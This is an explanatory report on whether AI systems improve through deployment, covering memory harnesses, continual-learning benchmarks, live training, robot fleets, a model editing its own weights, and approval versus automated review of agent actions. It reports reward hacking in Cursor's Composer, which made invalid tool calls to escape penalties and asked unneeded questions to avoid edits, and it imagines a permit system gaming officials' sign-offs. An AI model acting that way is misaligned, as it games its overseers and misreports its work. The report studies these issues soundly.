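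One version of the system had access to the documents but remembered nothing between attempts. Another kept a memory and learned from verdicts. After a success, it saved a rule of the form "when this situation arises, take this action", but after a failure it could save only a warning about what to avoid. Another version learned from corrections. After each failure, it also received a list of the steps that would have worked, which the model turned into a rule.

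| | No memory | Verdicts | Verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: average success rate | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: average success rate | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved at least once | 40 | not tested | 62 |

Verdicts raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weight model, to 1.6 times its level without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 after learning from verdicts and 22 after learning from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had previously failed.

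The averages understate how much the systems had improved by the end, because they include the first attempt, when the memory held nothing about the task. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 successes in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 26 to 48.

Tablan and his co-authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so they have an interest in the result. The design also favours memory, because each system attempted the same tasks again, and a correction after the first attempt comes close to giving the answer to the second. The model still has to recognise which rule applies, though, and the simulated customer can behave differently each time. Mistral Large never solved 62 of its 84 difficult tasks, even though it received the right steps after every failure.

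The first round is a better test of whether lessons from one task help with others. By the end of that round, the memory contained lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet Mistral Large solved only 9 tasks, up from 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, up from 22. Differences this small could easily be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule, so a lesson from one seldom helps with another. Similarly, remembering the permit agency's promise improves decisions about only one river.

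Each version ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. An official who reviews permits will sometimes be wrong, and this kind of harness would save her mistakes as rules.

### Why a high score need not mean learning

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses new assignments instead of repeated ones. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five linked assignments. In one task, a team maintains an old chip design. The system first lists which bug fixes from a newer version affect the team's chip, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter. Later it adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the chip's security and writes notices for customers. The system must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and what it saves in its harness carries over between tasks.

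The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it received feedback after a failure and could revise once. It completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores combine learning with the ability a system started with. A strong model might pass an assignment using only what it learned in training. A system that learned a lot from failing the first assignment of a task would still score zero on that task, because the four assignments it never reached also count as failures. The system's earlier files also stay in the workspace during a task, so a system that had saved no lessons could still open its old list of bug fixes.

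Rising pass rates within a task also don't prove that a system is learning. With feedback, the median system passed 55% of the second assignments it reached and 80% of the fifth. But it reached the fifth only in tasks where it had passed the first four, and those were probably the tasks that suited it best.

The median gain of 5.3 percentage points from feedback doesn't isolate learning either, since it includes the benefit of a second try. To measure what systems retain from one task to the next, researchers would need to rerun the same systems, wiping the harness before each task. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't report results for it.

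The benefit of feedback varied a lot between systems. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.3 points in the OpenClaw harness but gained 5.5 in another harness, Hermes-Agent. An agency therefore can't assume that a system will make good use of feedback just because its model is strong.

### When lessons interfere with each other

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured learning more directly in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They had a system practise two to four kinds of task in turn, 50 of each. The tasks included answering questions from databases, using software tools to carry out requests and running simulated science experiments. After each task, the system received only a pass or fail result. At regular points, they tested it on new tasks of every kind and compared the results with its accuracy before any practice,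 which averaged 62%.

Three methods of learning were tested with the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank saves a note after each task and later retrieves the note whose original task looks most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a set of instructions that the model reads before every task. Meta-Harness can change the instructions, the memory, the skill files and the control code, but it keeps a change only if accuracy improves on a trial set.

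For each kind of task, let B be the accuracy before any practice, A₁ the accuracy just after practising that kind, and A₂ the accuracy at the end of the whole sequence. The immediate gain is A₁ − B and the final gain is A₂ − B. Forgetting is A₁ − A₂, or zero if accuracy has not fallen. Interference is the average amount by which accuracy falls below B before the system has practised that kind of task at all. These are the averages over all the sequences, in percentage points:

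| Method | Immediate gain | Interference plus forgetting | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Later practice can make up for interference, and performance on some kinds of task improved after their own practice had ended, so the final gain doesn't simply equal the immediate gain minus the losses. The final gains varied between sequences. When the system moved between three databases, they were −1.7 points for GEPA, 0.3 for ReasoningBank and −1.5 for Meta-Harness. All three methods learned from verdicts alone, and corrections might have helped more.

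In one sequence that clearly illustrates forgetting, the system first practised requests that left out a necessary detail, so it needed to ask the user for it. GEPA raised accuracy on these from 53.8% to 69.3%. The system then practised similar requests that included every detail, where unnecessary questions counted against it. GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell the model to act without asking, and accuracy on the incomplete requests fell back to 56.3%. A rule to ask only when a detail is missing would have suited both kinds of request.

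ReasoningBank didn't overwrite its notes, but it often retrieved the wrong ones. Complete and incomplete requests were worded almost identically, so by the end 52% of incomplete requests retrieved a note from the complete ones. The gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. A permit system could make the same mistake if it retrieved notes by the wording of an application, since two farms might submit nearly identical forms for rivers with different histories.

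Practice on one kind of task can interfere with another that the system has not yet tried. After practising on two databases, GEPA instructed the model to explore the data before doing anything else. When the researchers tested the system on incomplete requests, which it had not yet practised, its accuracy was 6.8 points below where it had started. Later, GEPA condensed its seven sections of database advice into one to make room for new material, and the four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared.

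Mixing the kinds of task, as a real office would, did not solve the problem. In the longest sequence, GEPA's final gain was 5.8 points when each kind came in its own block but only 0.9 when the tasks came in random order. But in another sequence, which moved between very different kinds of work, GEPA added new sections and left its science advice intact, and the science gains remained.

Other comparisons have ranked the methods differently. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used each method to improve a system's harness on a set of difficult command-line tasks, then introduced new tasks and ran a second round of improvement. On the new tasks, the system improved with GEPA did worse than the original. Meta-Harness did well on them but gained nothing from the second round. Only RELAI-VCL, a method from RELAI, did well on the new tasks and then improved further in the second round.

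A partial remedy is to limit where each lesson applies. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a model repair programs with nine kinds of fault, such as mishandled boundary values. The average score was 0.775 with no learning. It fell to 0.713 when the model read its accepted lessons before every task, but rose to 0.816 when the model read the same lessons only for the kind of task that had produced them. In every run the lesson was about boundary errors, and on average it improved those repairs but worsened several other kinds.

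This remedy depends on knowing which lessons apply. The system in that comparison received a label for each kind of task. In a larger set of runs, it scored 0.848 with labels and 0.810 when it had to work out the kind of task for itself. In a separate test, the model scored 0.862 with the right lesson, 0.764 with no lesson, and 0.686 when deliberately given the wrong one. Every application to the permit agency names a river, so the agency could file the promise under that river, but a lesson about paper mills would be harder to place.

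### What use adds to training

Some systems in these experiments improved substantially with unchanged weights, so the results don't support the argument that latitude adds little because use itself adds little. The large improvements came mostly from repeated cases. On new tasks of a familiar kind, average final gains were below four points, and learning about one kind of task sometimes worsened performance on another.

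Use seems to improve a system most where training has left a gap. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model that was already good at the repairs. Its average score was 0.914 with lessons and 0.909 without, a difference that could be chance. In the banking tasks, the stronger model gained more than the weaker one, 14.9 points against 10.6. One likely reason is that even a model with greater general ability still has to learn how a particular bank wants requests handled.

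Skills written by people follow a similar pattern. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks and found that these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The pass rate rose by 28.8 points in natural science, where many tasks need specialised procedures, but by 11.6 points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, two fields that training covers more thoroughly.

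Lessons can improve how a model works as well as supply missing knowledge. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without skills. They found that the skill mainly helped the model follow a reliable procedure in 65.7% of the cases they classified, and mainly supplied a fact in only 4.5%. Most of their tests involved command-line work, where a model may know the relevant commands but use them in the wrong order. The promise about the river is a missing fact, so those proportions may not apply to the permit agency.

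The premise that training fixes an AI system's abilities therefore looks stronger for capability than for competence on the job. An AI system that issues permits won't learn much chemistry from the work, but it can learn facts about the agency's rivers that weren't in its training data.

### Latitude or only feedback?

None of these experiments compared otherwise identical systems with different permissions, so none directly measures how much discretion contributes to improvement. The systems all acted freely, but in simulations or isolated workspaces where mistakes did no harm. We can still get some idea of whether a system would need authority over real decisions to learn a given lesson by looking at where the lesson came from.

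Mistral Large improved more from corrections than from verdicts, and an agency can obtain corrections while keeping tight control. One ordinary source of feedback that Tablan and colleagues mention is a worker editing an AI system's draft before sending it. If an official changes the discharge limit in a draft permit and the harness saves her edit, the system receives a correction because it lacked the authority to issue the permit. If the system issued the permit alone, it might get only a verdict, perhaps years later. Its skill with limited authority, k′, could then be higher than its skill without that limit, k.

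This works only if the reviewer reads the drafts. If she signs everything, the harness may record her signature as confirmation that the draft was right, and the system will repeat its mistakes with more apparent evidence for them. An agency might also keep the edited permits but never give them to the system. In both cases the system learns little, and giving it more latitude wouldn't supply the missing feedback.

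A system can even improve without learning from its own work. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read-only access to the memory the other had built. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's memory, compared with 23.7% in the fourth round with its own corrected notes. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the memory of Mistral Large, the weaker model. Some system had to do the work that produced each memory, but the system that used it needed no extra discretion. An agency could share notes between its offices in the same way, if its contracts let it keep them.

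Models do not always write useful lessons for themselves, however. Li and colleagues asked models to write their own skills before attempting the tasks, and for three leading models this lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. Some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence, and in other cases the model never opened them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system that creates, tests and manages its own skills. These skills improved results compared with having none, but helped less than skills written by people.

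Experience of failure alone was not enough either. Jiang and colleagues had models turn five earlier runs into a skill, and tested the skills in six combinations of system and benchmark. When all five runs had succeeded, the skill improved performance in every combination, raising one system's success rate on command-line tasks from 59% to 75%. Skills made from five failed runs led to worse performance than no skill in all six combinations. One success among the five runs was enough to improve performance in every combination, though in one case by less than a percentage point.

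To improve, systems therefore seem to need examples of successful work or someone who can supply the right answer. An advisory system for routine permits can have both, because officials approve its good drafts and correct its bad ones. Discretion matters more when nobody knows the right answer in advance. In the banking tasks, the version that received only verdicts had to find a successful approach by trying different ones, and it solved only 5 of the 84 difficult tasks. This gain is small, but trial and error is the only way to improve when no reviewer can provide a correction.

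If a reviewer always strikes out an unusual permit condition, the system learns from her edits what she would have done, but not how the river would have responded. The harness may then save a rule against a condition that nobody has tried. That rule could be hard to remove. In *Learning on the Job*, the harness did not let later lessons contradict or weaken a verified rule. This restriction made sense in a simulation where every correction was right, but in an agency it could preserve a reviewer's mistake for years.

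Giving the system authority to impose the condition would create a chance to learn, but someone would still have to measure the water, connect the result to that permit and add it to the system's memory.

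## Does use change the weights, and will it do so more in future?

Notes about a river stay in one agency's harness, and the model must reread them before each decision. If a developer instead trains the model on what happened after each permit, the lesson goes into the weights and reaches every copy of the next version. The weights can still stay frozen while the system works. How much use changes the model then depends on how often the developer replaces the weights and what it trains the replacements on.

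### Training on users' reactions

In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains its programming model Composer on customers' everyday work, a method it calls real-time RL (short for reinforcement learning). As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and records how they respond to its work.
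2. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training procedure works out how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on the current model's own behaviour. Training on reactions to an older version might correct habits that the current one no longer has. Users' reactions are also so noisy that each update needs a large number of them.

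Cursor already trains Composer in close copies of a programmer's computer, but they leave out the programmer. Jackson and colleagues say the person directing the model is much harder to simulate than the machine running its commands. Another model could play the user, but Composer would then adapt to that model's reactions, including any that real people don't share.

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor didn't publish the underlying rates or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how large these changes are in practice or how much chance contributed. Users may also have been more satisfied simply because responses came faster. Cursor reported no comparison with a version given the same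 amount of extra simulated training, so the test doesn't show that Composer learned anything from live use that it couldn't have learned from simulation.

Composer didn't need much latitude to learn this way. The users who supplied the rewards were overseeing its work, and a rejected edit is as useful for training as an accepted one. However, latitude may affect the kind of feedback a model gets. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work in the background for several hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

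### Two unwanted habits

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so asking a question scores better. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed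 the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is only partly reassuring, because the scoring discarded the user's experience even though she might well have noticed a broken tool call.

A permit agency could have more trouble. If a developer rewarded the system whenever an official signed a draft, the system would learn to write drafts that officials sign and to send back the difficult cases. No user would notice the harm to the river in time to affect the reward.

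### Learning from a single attempt

Simulated training often compares several attempts at the same task, which is rarely possible in live use. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a system that learns from single attempts.

A deployer connects its harness to CLaaS as it would to any chat model. One processor answers requests while the system stores each attempt and its score. A second processor uses these records to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. CLaaS then loads the updated adapter into the model that is answering requests.

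The system can learn more from each attempt by reusing it, but stored attempts go out of date as the model changes. With one training method, keeping attempts for longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that.

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on a model with 8 billion weights. This model, the defender, had to follow a complicated set of rules while another model, the attacker, played the user and tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The test had 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the table shows how often the defender kept to the rules.

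| Method | Success on groups not yet met (%) | Later loss on earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Weight updates: REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Weight updates: PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Weight updates: SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

All three methods that changed the weights helped, but putting past examples in the prompt didn't. The best method, SDPO, used written feedback, while the other two used numerical scores. This fits the banking experiment, in which corrections led to more learning than verdicts, although the three methods also differ in other ways.

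By the end, the model had trained on all 100 scenarios, so the final column partly measures how well it remembered them. The 61.2% result for new groups is more informative, and it is still more than twice the starting rate. But this was a prototype with a simulated attacker and a single task. Fallah and colleagues also compared it with raw examples in a prompt, rather than with a memory of lessons the model had written for itself.

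### Robots that practise on the job

Robots provide stronger evidence that real work can teach a system something its preparation left out. A robot that has only imitated people makes small errors. Each error puts it in a situation slightly different from those in its training, where it is likely to make a bigger one. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes three stages of training used to address this. People first demonstrate a task by operating the robot remotely. The robot then attempts the task while an expert watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Finally, it practises alone.

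The company couldn't just have the robot imitate its own attempts, because it would repeat its mistakes. In a paper on the same model, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe training a second model to estimate how far the robot is from finishing a task. An action counts as good if the robot then makes enough progress compared with that estimate. The robot's model trains on all its actions, each labelled good or bad, and in use it is told to produce good ones.

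Training the robots on their own experience and on experts' corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on tasks involving espresso drinks and varied laundry.

Some improvement came from practice without corrections. Over two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts at folding T-shirts, successes per hour rose by 50%. In another test, the robots learned to fold a shirt with its collar centred and facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier version had often failed. After two rounds of 600 unassisted attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time.

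Amin and colleagues also trained a version without the unassisted attempts, using only demonstrations and corrections, and it was worse at folding laundry. This comes close to a test of the practice effect, since the missing experience came from times when nobody intervened. However, the weaker version also had less data, which may explain part of the difference. Physical Intelligence says corrections also aren't enough because an expert has to recognise the right moment to step in and then do the task well, which is easier with obvious mistakes than with small losses of speed or precision.

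People still had to judge each of the robots' attempts, reset the scene and retrain the model in batches. Each round of training started from the original pre-trained model, because building on the previous round could cause the model to drift.

Later projects have pooled the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used 16 two-armed robots to train one shared model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The model reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots. Experts taught its shared model at the start. After that, the model learned only from the robots' own actions, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

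That project used failures to identify which successes were most useful for training. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more heavily on what the robots had done at those moments. In phone packaging, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 95 to 118 out of 120 trials. Larger fleets generally did better even when each robot worked for the same length of time.

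The trials used robots that had contributed no training data. So a factory that never let its own robots practise could still benefit from other robots' practice if it received the shared model. Data from customers can help too. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave, a robot maker that uses its model for laundry, reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

The permit agency can't copy this approach directly. A robot can fail at folding shirts hundreds of times because a bad fold takes a moment to undo and the result of each attempt is clear straight away. Mistakes in discharge limits are harder to undo, and their effects take longer to appear.

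### A model that edited its own weights

People designed and ran the training in all these cases. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a model changed its own weights. The model, an open one with 27 billion weights, could write short programs to read and alter the weights, inspect its internal activity, and compare edited and unedited versions of itself on practice maths problems. The software blocked ordinary training methods, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning about it.

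In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its answers hit a length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, identified a direction along which they differed, and slightly weakened that direction in one early layer. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, the edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

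Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard that tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%, roughly 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. This edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of space. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the model finishing problems it already knew how to solve.

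The model could also repair damage. The researchers overwrote part of a copy with random numbers, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and told the model only that something was corrupted. It found the damaged part and restored accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It had also altered 19 healthy parts of the copy, and without those changes accuracy would have reached 55%.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. The one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve anything, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

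Even the largest model's improvements didn't accumulate, because each session began with the original weights. It also learned from graded practice problems rather than from doing a job. Fan and colleagues suggest that future models could rewrite themselves between tasks, but they want every new version tested for safety and confirmed by a person before use.

### Will more learning happen on the job?

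In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of such learning was holding AI back. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and found it hard to get ordinary, humanlike work out of them. A human assistant gets better with feedback over several months, but a model starts each session afresh.

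Relying on longer prompts would take a lot of computation, according to a summary of a July 2025 interview in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). In a standard model, the computation needed to relate every part of a text to every other part grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would make the text 500 times as long and multiply that computation by 250,000. A harness can avoid some of this by retrieving only the relevant notes, but it then has to pick the right ones, which the memory systems in the previous section often failed to do.

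In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument from developers' behaviour. Developers were paying for special training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this would be pointless if models that could learn like people were close, because those models could pick up the skills at work. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a developer might still prefer to teach a common skill once and copy it than have thousands of customers wait while their systems learn it.

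David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect experience to become the main source of improvement. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve strong models, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future systems to learn from continuous streams of experience over months or years.

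Their argument also applies to approval requirements. They distinguish rewards based on how a person judges an action beforehand from rewards based on its consequences. A system that learns only from prior judgements cannot discover a better strategy if its judges don't recognise that it is better. Training on officials' decisions would therefore have the same limit as saving their edits in a harness, because neither shows what effect a condition would have had if officials always reject it.

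Some of Silver and Sutton's evidence, however, concerns practice before release. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. This shows how much a system can learn from experience when a program provides the feedback, without a customer giving it authority.

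The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the world developers can simulate. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continuously. Its founders believe the world is far more complex than any simulator. Permit work fits that view better than mathematics does, but learning from it would be slow because, as Silver and Sutton themselves point out, real actions take time to show their effects.

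Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects systems to learn on the job. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people lack much knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined a superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel replied that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learned, which human workers cannot do.

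If Sutskever is right, the comparison with the junior official becomes much closer. A system that starts without the skills for the job would need room to make mistakes, and an agency that allowed no mistakes would prevent some of its learning. The incentive effect still wouldn't follow, because an eager learner might study whether or not it expected to make the decisions.

Drexler's 2019 report on how AI would develop separated the process that learns from the system that performs a task. Live training still keeps the two separate. Each version of Composer is fixed while it works, and a distinct procedure produces the next. Even when the model edited itself, the version doing the reasoning stayed unchanged throughout the session, and its edits affected only the version under test. New versions now come much faster than in a traditional release cycle, so the separation is less visible to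 users.

Branwen argued in 2016 that systems free to choose their actions would learn better, partly because they could choose informative experiences. The live systems described here make little use of that advantage. Users decide what Composer works on, and Amin and colleagues say their robots rely on random variation and human corrections to find new approaches, so neither case shows how much a system would gain by choosing its own experiments. The self-editing model comes closer, since it chose which edits to test, but only in a closed environment and without authority over anyone's work.

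Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel did not expect AI systems to learn on the job within the next few years, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. By August 2026, Patel was describing the consequences of such learning in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. One prediction was that the boundary between training and deployment would disappear, which would undermine safety rules that assume a developer finishes a model before releasing it.

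### Who decides whether experience reaches the weights

The developer of a commercial model usually decides whether and how use changes its weights. Cursor chooses which reactions to record, how to score them and when to release a new version, while its customers influence the weights only through how they use the product. A deployer of an open-weight model can make these choices itself, for example by using a system like CLaaS to train an adapter. Fan and colleagues' model decided whether to submit its edits, but only after people had given it access to its weights, supplied the practice problems and set the limits of the session.

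If the permit agency gave the system more latitude, that alone would therefore not change the model's weights. Someone would have to measure the results of the system's decisions, whoever trains the model would have to use those results, and the improved version would have to reach the agency. If the agency rents a commercial model, it controls the system's permissions and perhaps the measurements, but not the training.

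Local lessons would also be hard to teach this way, because Cursor's updates draw on billions of tokens from many users, and one promise about one river would have almost no effect on a shared model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could hold more local knowledge, and an agency's own adapter might do the same. For a single fact, though, a note in the harness is simpler, and an official can read and correct it.

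Frequent updates also make a track record harder to use. An agency might watch a system for a year before letting it issue routine permits alone. If the developer releases a new version every few hours, most of that record will concern versions no longer in use. The agency would need to know how much had changed, or keep testing the system after granting the extra discretion.

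## What do limits on discretion cost in practice?

One agency might ban its AI permit system, while another requires an official to sign every permit the system drafts. Both limit the system's discretion, but only the ban stops people from using it. Much of the evidence compares organisations that use AI with organisations that don't, so it shows what a company gains by adopting an AI system and would lose by giving it up. The company might lose much less by keeping the system and supervising it.

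A supervised system still does work, and the people who check it produce feedback. The banking systems learned more from corrections than from being told only whether they were right, so a system may learn more from an official who edits its drafts than from succeeding on its own.

### Five kinds of limit

Limits differ in how much they take away from immediate output, practice and the track record:

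| Limit | Output lost | Practice lost | Track record lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Time spent waiting, and sound work that reviewers reject | Rejected actions and long unassisted runs | Long runs; single actions too if reviewers don't really check |
| Restricted tools or data | Work that needs them | Experience with them | Evidence about using them |
| Short running time | Long tasks | Recovering from errors late in a task | Evidence about long tasks |
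| Advice only | Work that people must now carry out | Results of rejected advice | Evidence about carrying decisions out |
| No use at all | Everything | Everything in that organisation | Everything in that organisation |

Many software developers prefer to approve AI work before it takes effect. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 answers from 448 developers about how much AI autonomy they would accept in particular tasks. The median answer let AI produce the work but required the developer's explicit approval. Developers wanted to keep more control over tasks that depend on context, such as code review.

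Some forms of approval preserve more feedback than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand control back so that the user can change the details. The user's changes show the system how to correct the action, which a simple yes or no would not.

Some restrictions on tools leave most of a system's choices open. By default, OpenAI's programming tool Codex can read files, edit them in a chosen folder and run commands inside a sealed workspace, and it needs permission for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the workspace. Codex could try those actions, fail and try again without asking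 anyone. By contrast, a permit system without river monitoring data can't do part of its job.

### What only latitude provides

A system needs latitude to complete long runs without help, and to experience the results of choices that a reviewer would have changed.

The other 720 actions in OpenAI's sample would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. OpenAI instead had a separate AI reviewer judge them. It approved 713 and refused 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user only 3 times. If q is the chance that an action causes a stop, and stops occur independently, the chance of completing n actions without one is

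$$(1-q)^n$$

The chance of finishing a 100-action task without a stop is less than one in a thousand under manual approval (q = 0.072) and about 97% with the automatic reviewer (q = 0.0003). Real stops probably cluster, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. But a sleeping user cannot approve actions, and Trębacz and colleagues say that the default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

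Long runs also give a system practice in repairing its own earlier errors, though a developer can provide much of that practice in training.

People can still give feedback to a model that doesn't need their approval to act. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the most common reason for interrupting the model, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. People can do this while watching the model work, and the harness can save what they say.

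### How much latitude do users give?

The same study measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers.

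Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

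None of this shows what caused the longer turns. Faster models shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the mix of users kept changing. When the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic also did not randomly assign some users to give the model less latitude, so better models may have caused the fall in interventions rather than resulted from it.

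Later figures complicate the argument from steady growth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, found that the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90. A new model can therefore affect running time, though curiosity about the model may explain some of the spike. Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

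People also use similar tools differently depending on where they work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up how long each person's Codex agents ran in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, because several agents can run at once. Totals were much lower outside the company, where about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time that week.

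Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain such gaps, because people with the same models would then use them in similar ways. But OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, share advice about the tools and often do work that suits the tools. An outside company could give Codex just as much latitude and still find less for it to do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft also say models can do more than people ask of them, a claim that benefits all three companies if customers believe it.

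### What happens when approval becomes automatic?

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of those requests.

If users refuse only 3% of actions, requiring approval takes away few chances for an AI to learn by trying what a reviewer would forbid. The main drawbacks are then the time spent waiting and the long runs that users never start. The figure also suggests that many users weren't reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists how long people take to approve, and how often they edit or reject, as evidence of whether approval is working.

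Anthropic tested this review with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also didn't measure how much work anyone completed.

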